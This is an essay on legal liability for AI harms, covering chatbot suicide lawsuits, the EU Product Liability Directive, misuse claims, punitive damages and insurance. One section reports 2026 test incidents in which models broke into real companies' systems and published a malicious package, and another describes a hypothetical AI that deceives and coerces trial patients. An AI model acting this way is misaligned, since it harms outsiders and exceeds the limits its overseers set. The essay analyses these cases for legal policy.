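Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. In its strict form, the plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Bystanders can sue as well as buyers. A manufacturing defect may affect only some units, such as one cracked bottle in a thousand, but every copy of a model is identical, so AI cases concern defects in design and warnings.

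California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, the plaintiff must show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This is close to the Hand formula, except that the manufacturer has the burden of proof. Many other states require the plaintiff to identify a safer alternative design, such as a chatbot that ends a conversation when a user describes plans for suicide. A product can also be defective if it lacks an adequate warning about a danger the manufacturer knew or should have known about.

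All this applies only if the AI system is a product, a word American courts have traditionally used for physical objects. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who became critically ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* sued its publisher. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass. A chatbot has features of both, since it is an engineered system with safety settings but usually does harm through words.

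*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first important American test. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida after long and intimate conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. In October 2024 she sued the company, its two founders and Google, alleging negligence, defective design, failure to warn and other wrongs. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars tort suits over allegedly harmful speech by technology companies (*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026)).

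In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead, including the claims about design and warnings. Reports differ on whether the ruling settled that the app is a product. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) treats the question as decided, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes it as still open. The judge did call the app a product, but only insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expression within it. This leaves room for dispute, because a plaintiff will attribute a harmful reply to bad design and the company will call it expression. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, filed a *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) to get a higher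 court to consider the case.

The parties settled before the judge reached the merits, so no higher court decided the issue. Court filings disclosed the settlement in January 2026. *Garcia* shows that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss, but it does not bind other courts or show that a jury would have found the app defective. On 12 October 2026, Character.AI announced that it had entered bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer, citing legal and regulatory difficulties among its reasons (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

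### The ChatGPT cases and a verdict on social media

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known case still in progress. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued in San Francisco in August 2025. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists claims of strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and breach of California's unfair competition law. The parents allege that ChatGPT failed to disengage when it should have and that OpenAI's effort to keep users engaged conflicted with its safety measures. OpenAI denies that it caused the death, saying that ChatGPT repeatedly directed the boy to seek help and that he broke the company's terms of use by getting around its safeguards. According to Mondaq, the court has not resolved duty, defect or causation.

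In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits, including *Raine*, so that one judge could handle their common questions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm. Five of the eight cases that The Volokh Conspiracy describes concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, which suggests that the problem is not limited to children using a product made for adults. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October and expects them to join the group. One concerns a 15-year-old who died. In the other two, living plaintiffs say that months of conversation with ChatGPT caused psychosis.

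Causation will be hard to prove in many of these cases. People become suicidal for several reasons at once, and courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the death. But the plaintiffs have an unusual advantage because the transcripts preserve what the chatbot wrote and when. To rule out other explanations, the October complaint about the 15-year-old also stresses that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause.

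Social media litigation offers the closest guide to what a jury might do. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The court had refused to treat the platforms as products, so the plaintiff won on negligence alone (SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*). This suggests that the dispute over the word "product" matters less than the attention it gets, because a plaintiff who can prove a careless design may not need strict liability. YouTube settled with another young plaintiff in June, shortly before the second trial (Claims Journal's *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children* (2026)), and Meta settled during jury selection (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). These settlements set no precedent for later plaintiffs.

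McIntyre reports that OpenAI has also used the free-speech defence, arguing in the Tumbler Ridge cases that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games. If courts accept that argument without qualification, most chatbot suits will fail regardless of what the plaintiffs can prove about design. Internet companies usually rely instead on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. It fits chatbots poorly because the model generates the reply itself.

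### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

EU legislation has settled the question that *Garcia* left open. The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Each member state must write the rules into its own law. They apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

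Liability is strict, but the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the cause was a software update, or a missing security update, under its control. It may also have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict that defence.

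Many claims about complex technology fail because they are hard to prove. Under the directive, once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, where plaintiffs can already demand internal documents before trial. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

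The court must also presume causation if the claimant has proved a defect and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. For a family like the Raines, these rules could require the company to explain why its model behaved as it did, which the family would have to do in an American court.

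Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, so a company that runs a hospital cannot. The damage must be death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. The preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a woman who had followed a newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company whose chatbot gives similar advice will probably cite that case, and the claimant will answer that a chatbot is software, which the directive explicitly covers.

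The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped claimants who fall outside these limits. It would have made it easier to prove causation in fault-based claims and to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year. A business that loses money because of someone else's AI system therefore still depends on the ordinary tort law of the country concerned.

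### A user who turns a model against a stranger

Ball argues that the makers of general-purpose technologies should not be liable for their customers' misuse, and his proposal for certifying developers would protect them from such claims. The intuition comes from older technologies such as computers, telephones and electricity. Criminals use them every day, and hardly anyone thinks the manufacturer or the utility should compensate the victims. The maker of a general-purpose tool cannot foresee all its uses, and the person who chooses to commit a crime is the obvious one to blame. If developers had to pay for every misuse, they would also restrict abilities that honest people need. The hospital's own security staff, for example, might want a model that is good at finding weaknesses in networks.

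The Supreme Court reasoned along similar lines in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man whom the Islamic State killed in Istanbul had sued social media companies for aiding and abetting the group. The court unanimously ruled for the companies, because they had offered the group the same service as everyone else and had no special connection to the attack. But the relatives sued under a federal terrorism statute and had to show that the companies knowingly assisted the group, which a negligence plaintiff would not have to prove.

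The main reply to Ball is that a chatbot company has much more control than a utility. A company that runs a model on its own servers processes every request and can refuse it, suspend the user or ask a person to review it, whereas an electricity supplier can't tell what a customer is doing with the current. Ball's own paper supports this reply. He lists monitoring for illicit requests and resistance to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions) among the safeguards for frontier AI, and writes that only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility for such tasks. If only the developer can take a precaution, there is good reason to make it pay when it carelessly fails to do so. Ball would rather have private certifiers than juries decide which precautions are enough, but he accepts that someone should judge developers.

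Tort law also holds some suppliers responsible for misuse. Someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk driver, for example, can be liable for negligent entrustment. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco in April, applies this theory to ChatGPT. The plaintiff says that the model encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions during a mental-health crisis and that he then harassed her (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026)). Her claim will be strong only if OpenAI had reason to know that this particular user was dangerous, not just that some of its hundreds of millions of users are bound to be.

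The Florida State University shooting is a harder case for plaintiffs. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed in April 2025, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. State authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT told the gunman when and where the campus would be busiest and gave him information about his weapon (Martin 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* argues that the answers were neutral and that the questions did not obviously reveal an intent to kill. Joshi's complaint, quoted by CyberScoop, argues that the questions "cumulatively" showed cause for concern. OpenAI wants the suit dismissed, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi replies that the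 First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

Much depends on the word "cumulatively". If a reasonable developer only has to judge each question separately, the case is weaker, because most of the gunman's questions could have come from a student or a hunter. If it has to connect questions that a user asks over weeks, the case is stronger, but companies would then be under legal pressure to keep long records on all their users and report some of them to the police. Joshi would also have trouble proving causation, because the gunman could have found much of the same information with a search engine.

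A complete shield from liability for misuse goes too far, because it would protect even a company that ignored strong warnings about a specific user. Negligence law can already reject weak cases by requiring foreseeability and causation. Ball's better point is that a developer will not know which precautions were enough until a jury decides years later, and the answer may differ from state to state.

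Developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, have a stronger case for protection. They usually cannot monitor how the models are used, and Ball notes that a malicious user can often remove the safeguards with little computing power. A court could fairly examine only their decision to publish. The hospital's claim also focuses on the decision to release. It argues that a test beforehand would have shown that the model needed stronger safeguards, so its claim does not depend on whether the developer should have noticed one suspicious user.

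### When a model breaks into a company during a test

In the summer of 2026, several developers' own models attacked outsiders with no malicious user involved. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems, according to CNN and The Indian Express. California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face concerns similar events at OpenAI, but the plaintiff is the state, and private claims would look different.

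| Possible claimant | Likely loss | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The company whose systems the model entered | Investigation, repairs, lost business | The loss may be purely economic |
| The repository's operator | Staff time spent removing the package | A small loss, also economic |
| Someone who installed the package | Corrupted or stolen data | Linking the damage to that package |
| A person whose records the model read | Anxiety, a higher risk of fraud | Showing an actual injury |

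Breach would be unusually easy to prove. Checking that a test network has no connection to the internet costs very little compared with the damage a hacking model might do, so failing to check would clearly be negligent under the Hand formula. Courts also sometimes let a jury infer negligence when the defendant controlled the cause of an accident that doesn't normally happen without negligence. Here the developer controlled the model, the network and the instructions. Anthropic concluded in its own assessment that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, which would also help a plaintiff. The developer might argue that the attack was unforeseeable, but attacking reachable systems is roughly what a model is told to do in a hacking test. Under AB 316, the developer could not use the model's autonomy alone as a defense.

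A company whose computer systems an AI model entered without permission would have difficulty proving the kind of loss the law compensates. If the model only looked around, the company might have spent $200,000 on investigators but suffered no property damage, and a negligence claim might fail for that reason. Trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's belongings, doesn't obviously help. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court required some harm to the computer system itself or to another legally protected interest, and unwelcome emails to Intel's staff were not enough. The company would have a stronger claim if the model had altered files or slowed down a server.

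The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue over the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion, usually once that cost reaches $5,000 within a year. But the victim must prove that the intruder intentionally accessed a computer without permission. The engineers intended the model to attack a simulated target and did not know that the target was real. A court would have to decide whether the model's behaviour can satisfy the intent requirement of a statute written for human hackers. The claim would be much stronger if staff noticed the intrusion and let the test continue.

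Product liability fits these cases poorly because a developer has not yet sold an experimental model that it runs in its own laboratory. The European directive would also exclude most of these claimants because they are companies. A plaintiff might instead argue that testing a hacking model is an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, for which courts impose strict liability. That argument is weaker if reasonable care can make the activity safe. If a misconfigured network caused the harm, the misconfiguration would be the plaintiff's best evidence of negligence, but it would also give the developer its best argument against strict liability, which is that reasonable care would have prevented the harm.

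## Whether the threat of damages makes developers careful enough

The main argument for using lawsuits to make AI safer is that developers will take more care if they expect to pay for the harm their models cause. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives the standard account of when liability controls a risk better than rules set in advance. This depends on whether the government or companies know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

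### Liability or regulation

A regulator has to know which precautions are worth requiring. Liability leaves more of that choice to the company, so it works best where companies know much more than officials do. Frontier AI looks like such a case, because the developers employ most of the leading experts and control access to the models. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, calls this the key advantage of liability. He doubts that even the developers know how to build safe systems, and he wants developers who are unsure about a model to wait until they have better tools for studying it.

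Good information only helps if the company draws the right conclusion from it. The threat of damages will not deter a developer that is sure nothing will go wrong. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. This is a form of the winner's curse, the tendency for auctions to be won by the bidder who most overestimates the value of the prize.

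Companies escape lawsuits when victims don't know who hurt them or can't prove it. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which reviewed about 30,000 patient records from New York hospitals in 1984, shows how often this can happen. It found 280 patients injured by negligent care, only eight of whom had filed a malpractice claim.

The families in the ChatGPT cases have transcripts, but the victim of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it keeps logs that could connect the model to the attack, but there is much less evidence if it has published the weights. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the need to prove causation therefore gives developers an incentive to publish weights, which is the riskier kind of release.

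Liability costs less to run than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts do nothing until someone sues, while a regulator has to inspect everyone. But each lawsuit is expensive. Studdert and colleagues (2006) examined 1,452 closed American malpractice claims and found that 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and courts for every dollar paid in compensation. Claims about AI models are at least as technical, so many small injuries will not be worth suing over.

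Shavell concluded that it was fairly sensible for societies to leave typical accidents mainly to tort law and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI creates both kinds of risk. When a chatbot encourages a suicide, there is an identifiable victim, a written record and a loss that the company can usually pay for. A model that helped someone start an epidemic might leave no such record, and no company could pay for the deaths. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell found that using both liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators know too little about the risk and companies do not expect to pay for all the harm.

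### A company can lose only what it has

A defendant is judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages it might owe. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident, and its developer has assets of $5 billion. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A precaution that costs $2 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 million a year, so the developer ought to take it.

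The developer's own calculation is different because it can lose at most $5 billion:

saving to the developer = reduction in probability × the harm or its assets, whichever is smaller

Halving a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing $5 billion reduces a developer's expected loss by $250,000. A developer that cares only about money will not spend $2 million to do that.

The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $40 billion. Some developers have that much. Alphabet, which owns Google, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so it could eventually pay for an accident of this size. For Alphabet, the judgment-proof problem arises only with accidents that cost trillions. It arises with much smaller accidents for a company whose value depends on investors' hopes for its next model, because a disaster would destroy much of that value before the victims could collect.

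If a company expects an accident to bankrupt it, a worse accident would cost it nothing more. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release.

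Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better here, because a developer that takes reasonable care can hope to keep its assets. In his second example, a developer with $5 billion chooses how much to spend on preventing a $200 billion disaster. The last two columns of this table are calculated from his figures.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected total cost, strict liability | Society's expected total cost |
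|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic measures, although society would be best off with the comprehensive ones. Under negligence, if courts accepted the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer could pay $50 million for them and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic measures. But the comprehensive measures would not be worthwhile for the developer even if they guaranteed that it would win in court, because it would be spending $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million. The developer in the earlier example would still not take the $2 million precaution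 under negligence, which would raise the most it was willing to pay from $250,000 to only $500,000.

Liability can even make a company in trouble more reckless. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer awaiting trial over a disaster it caused may gamble on a risky new model, because success might save the company and another accident would cost it little. Compulsory insurance would help with all of these problems, but Weil says that policies usually cover at most about $10 billion.

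### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes applying strict liability to training and deploying advanced AI systems that are hard to predict or control, treating this as an abnormally dangerous activity. He would also have courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could have turned into disasters.

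Weil wants strict liability because negligence cases usually concern how carefully someone did something, and rarely whether they should have done it at all. After a road accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. He infers that a developer could escape liability if its only safe option was not to build the model.

Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Courts could treat the release of a dangerous model the same way. He also found no case in which a developer had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's misbehaviour. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan has the better argument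 on this point, although strict liability would still spare plaintiffs the expense of proving carelessness.

The punitive damages are the more original part. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and if an AI system killed a million people, the victims' families could collect only a small part of what the developer owed. Weil would therefore make developers pay for these risks earlier, when a related but much smaller accident reaches court. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and some suffer serious side effects. The developer was lucky that the system's willingness to deceive people came to light through such limited harm.

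Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for the punitive award to each plaintiff:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- **S** is the plaintiff's punitive award.
- **N** is the expected harm for which no court could make the developer pay. The jury would use the estimate that a reasonable person would have made when the developer trained or deployed the system.
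- **CP** is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and **CT** is the total compensable harm that the system could be expected to cause.
- **EP** measures how far preventing the plaintiff's kind of injury would also prevent the disaster. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If they cut the risk of disaster by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- **EA** is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

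Suppose the developer with $5 billion built the clinical-trial system, which also carried the 1 in 10,000 risk of a $100 billion accident. The developer would be unable to pay for $95 billion of the harm, so N is $95 billion ÷ 10,000, or $9.5 million. If the system was expected to cause $20 million in injuries to patients, a patient with $1 million in damages has a 5% share. Suppose her injury also came from the system's deception, which makes it twice as closely related to the disaster as the average injury. Her punitive award would be $9.5 million × 0.05 × 2, or $950,000.

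If courts applied the formula accurately, the developer would expect to pay $9.5 million in punitive damages across all its cases. The precaution that halves the risk would then save it $4.75 million in punitive damages plus the original $250,000, for a total of $5 million. This equals the precaution's value to society, so the developer would buy it.

The result depends on how courts measure CT. Weil suggests that they could mostly add up the harm the system has actually done. But if the system had only a 10% chance of injuring any patients, the expected harm beforehand was $2 million rather than $20 million, and the patient's award should be $9.5 million. If courts used the actual harm, the developer would expect to pay only a tenth of the punitive damages needed for deterrence.

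For the largest risks, the award could itself be too big to collect. Weil's example is a system with a one in a million chance of causing human extinction. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. A developer with $5 billion could not pay this either, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

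The proposal also works only if near misses occur. If a dangerous system is likely to behave well until it causes a catastrophe, courts will have no smaller case in which to charge the developer for the risk. Weil accepts this limit, and in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* he also accepts that developers might eliminate small, visible failures without doing much about large ones. He therefore wants juries to give heavy weight to EP.

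Near misses do occur. In the hacking tests of 2026, models broke into real companies' systems. But a court can award punitive damages only to a plaintiff who wins, and many of those companies would struggle to win.

### What American courts would allow

Under current law, punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness. Weil told AXRP that courts are unlikely to drop this requirement and have not so far accepted academic arguments for basing punitive damages on deterrence. Ramakrishnan thinks some developers would meet the requirement anyway. He expects that a developer that defended a dangerous release by saying it had no way to reduce the risk "would invite a punitive damages award". That seems right for a developer that saw alarming test results and released the model regardless. It is less convincing for a developer that reasonably estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000, but that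 developer would also owe punitive damages under Weil's formula.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits the size of punitive awards. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected $2 million in punitive damages for a customer who had lost $4,000 because BMW sold him a repainted car as new. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The patient's $950,000 award would easily pass, and $9.5 million would be close to the limit. With an $80 billion extinction risk, the formula would give her $8 billion, which is 8,000 times her compensation.

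One precedent, *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), helps Weil. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that the potential harm that counted in *TXO* was harm to the plaintiff, and that juries may not punish a defendant directly for injuring other people. Almost all of N is potential harm to other people. This rule may be a more serious obstacle than the ratio, because it applies even when the award is modest.

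The Court also compares punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct. A developer could therefore cite California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation to argue against a large award.

A state legislature could remove the malice requirement by statute, and Weil thinks this would also give companies the fair notice that due process requires. But such a statute might not overcome *Philip Morris*. A legislature could avoid that case by taxing developers according to the risk they create. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) found that such a tax should only make up for the harm that lawsuits miss, because a tax requires the state to estimate expected harm, while liability only requires companies to pay for harm that occurs.

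Weil's punitive damages lose that advantage because a jury has to estimate N. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he replies that every policy on AI risk depends at least implicitly on such an estimate. That is true, but many policies need a much less precise estimate. A regulator deciding whether to require a $50,000 test only has to know that the risk is not tiny. But if a jury's estimate of N is ten times too high, the award will be ten times too high.

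### Evidence from medicine and consumer products

AI lawsuits are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on safety, so the best evidence comes from other fields, such as medicine. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied the American military health system, where active-duty patients could not sue over treatment at military hospitals but their family members could. When some of those hospitals closed, active-duty patients moved to civilian hospitals, where they could sue. The results suggest that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The threat of a lawsuit apparently led doctors to provide extra care that had little visible benefit.

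Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, found clearer effects on safety. They used American birth records from 1989 to 2001, when states changed their tort rules at different times. Complications of labour became more common after states capped damages for pain and suffering, and less common after states limited the rule that lets a victim collect the whole award from whichever defendant has the most money. Limiting that rule made each defendant pay more of the damages it was to blame for.

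These results are unusual, though. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no significant link between a higher risk of liability and better care.

A 1994 federal law protected manufacturers of small aircraft from most lawsuits over a plane once it was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that planes became less likely to have an accident after they passed that age. Owners and pilots seem to have been more careful when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. Similarly, a business might be less careful with an AI model if it could make the developer pay for harm caused by its own misuse. Bystanders such as the hospital's patients have no comparable way to protect themselves.

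*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) examines large American manufacturers. At the average level of liability costs in the sample, liability increased spending on research and development relative to sales by 15%, but very high liability costs reduced it. Some of the extra research presumably made products safer, but the study measured spending, not injuries.

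These studies show that liability changes behaviour, but they provide much weaker evidence that it prevents harm. They also reveal little about catastrophes, because they cover doctors and aircraft manufacturers, whose accidents are common enough to count. Ramakrishnan cites research which found that the reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose. If so, even a judgment-proof developer has reason to fear a lawsuit that would reveal what it did.

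### The incentive not to look

A developer that tests its model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, may create evidence against itself. A test that finds nothing helps the developer show that it took reasonable care, but if the test finds a serious problem and the developer releases the model anyway, the results show that it knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that tort law can therefore discourage companies from investigating risks or disclosing what they find. Makers of chemicals and cars have the same incentive, but regulators can require them to test or report. Society also relies unusually heavily on AI developers to discover what their products can do.

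Switching to strict liability would only partly help. Plaintiffs would no longer need test results to prove carelessness, but they could still use them to prove causation or win punitive damages. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, arguing in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said the same about nuclear operators. This is plausible for a developer that expects its records to look good, but the more a developer has to hide, the less reason it has to keep records.

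Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could increase damages when a developer failed to look for the harm it caused or to hire independent investigators. Not knowing about a harm would then cost a developer more than a bad test result, at least if the developer could pay. He doubts this would be enough, and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate risks and give outsiders the power to check.

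### Delay, private settlements and juries

The malpractice claims that Studdert and colleagues examined took an average of five years from injury to resolution, while AI companies release new models several times a year. The complaint in *Raine* concerns a model that OpenAI launched in May 2024 and alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. By the time a jury decides whether that was careless, the model will be several generations old.

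Weil answers that deterrence depends on what companies expect, so a developer that foresees a large award will be careful before any court has ruled. But developers cannot easily predict how courts will apply old rules to a new technology, and courts cannot announce their position in advance. Weil acknowledges that if AI advances very suddenly, early cases will come too late to create the right expectations, and he suggests that legislatures act beforehand. He also notes, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that if one company's progress pushes its rivals to move faster and take less care, courts could not sensibly hold that company liable for the harm its rivals cause.

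Most claims end in a settlement, which pays the victim, but other people may learn very little from it. The parties in *Garcia*, for example, did not announce the terms of their settlement.

General Motors' faulty ignition switches show that lawsuits can expose defects that regulators miss, but that this can take years. The switches could turn off a moving car and disable its airbags. GM settled some early cases confidentially. Then the parents of Brooke Melton, a nurse who died in a 2010 crash, sued, and an engineer working for them discovered that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number. In 2014, nearly four years after the crash, GM began a recall that grew to 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

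Jurors in an AI case would also have little training for judging technical disputes, so they would rely on expert witnesses. Ramakrishnan warns that plaintiffs may struggle to find any. Many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, and testing organisations depend on developers for access to their models. He would therefore let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, even if the plaintiff had no expert on the point.

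Evidence from medicine suggests that the liability system handles technical disputes imperfectly but much better than chance. Claims led to payment 73% of the time when Studdert's reviewers judged that a medical error had caused an injury, and 28% of the time when they found an injury but no error. Most of those claims were settled, so the figures reflect lawyers' predictions of what juries would decide as well as actual verdicts.

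Weil argues that inaccurate awards are acceptable as long as juries do not consistently award too much or too little. This holds only if the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose the correct award is $4 billion, and juries are equally likely to award nothing or $8 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $5 billion pays either nothing or $5 billion, for an average of $2.5 billion. Random errors by juries therefore weaken deterrence most in cases where the correct award would already come close to bankrupting the developer.

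Despite these weaknesses, tort law can deal with dangers that no legislator foresaw. Ball notes that several legal thresholds written before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, failed to cover those models even though they were plainly at the frontier. A duty of reasonable care has no such threshold, and it can also apply when a model escapes from a test or a thief steals its weights. Courts can refine the duty with each new case. This works best for injuries that are individually small enough to pay for and common enough to produce many cases. For example, a few judgments about how chatbots answer suicidal users could change how every developer designs them.

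## Insurance, liability caps and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause. The law forbids the company to operate unless an insurer has agreed to pay its victims up to a set amount, much as most countries require of drivers. The insurer charges for the risk every year, so the company must budget this year for an accident that might happen in 2040.

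### How a premium can pay for a precaution

In the earlier example, a developer with $5 billion refused a $2 million precaution that would have halved a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of a $100 billion accident, because it would have saved the developer only $250,000. Suppose the law requires $50 billion of cover and an insurer prices it accurately, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit. The premium is $50 billion ÷ 10,000, or $5 million a year. The precaution would halve the premium, so the developer would save $2.5 million by spending $2 million.

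| Compulsory cover | Annual premium | Premium with the precaution | Saving | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15.5 billion | $1.55 million | $775,000 | $775,000 | No |
| $40 billion | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million | Break-even |
| $50 billion | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |

Even a developer that is sure nothing will go wrong has to pay the premium. Trout adds that insurers tend to charge extra when they are uncertain about a risk, which gives a developer a reason to produce evidence about its model.

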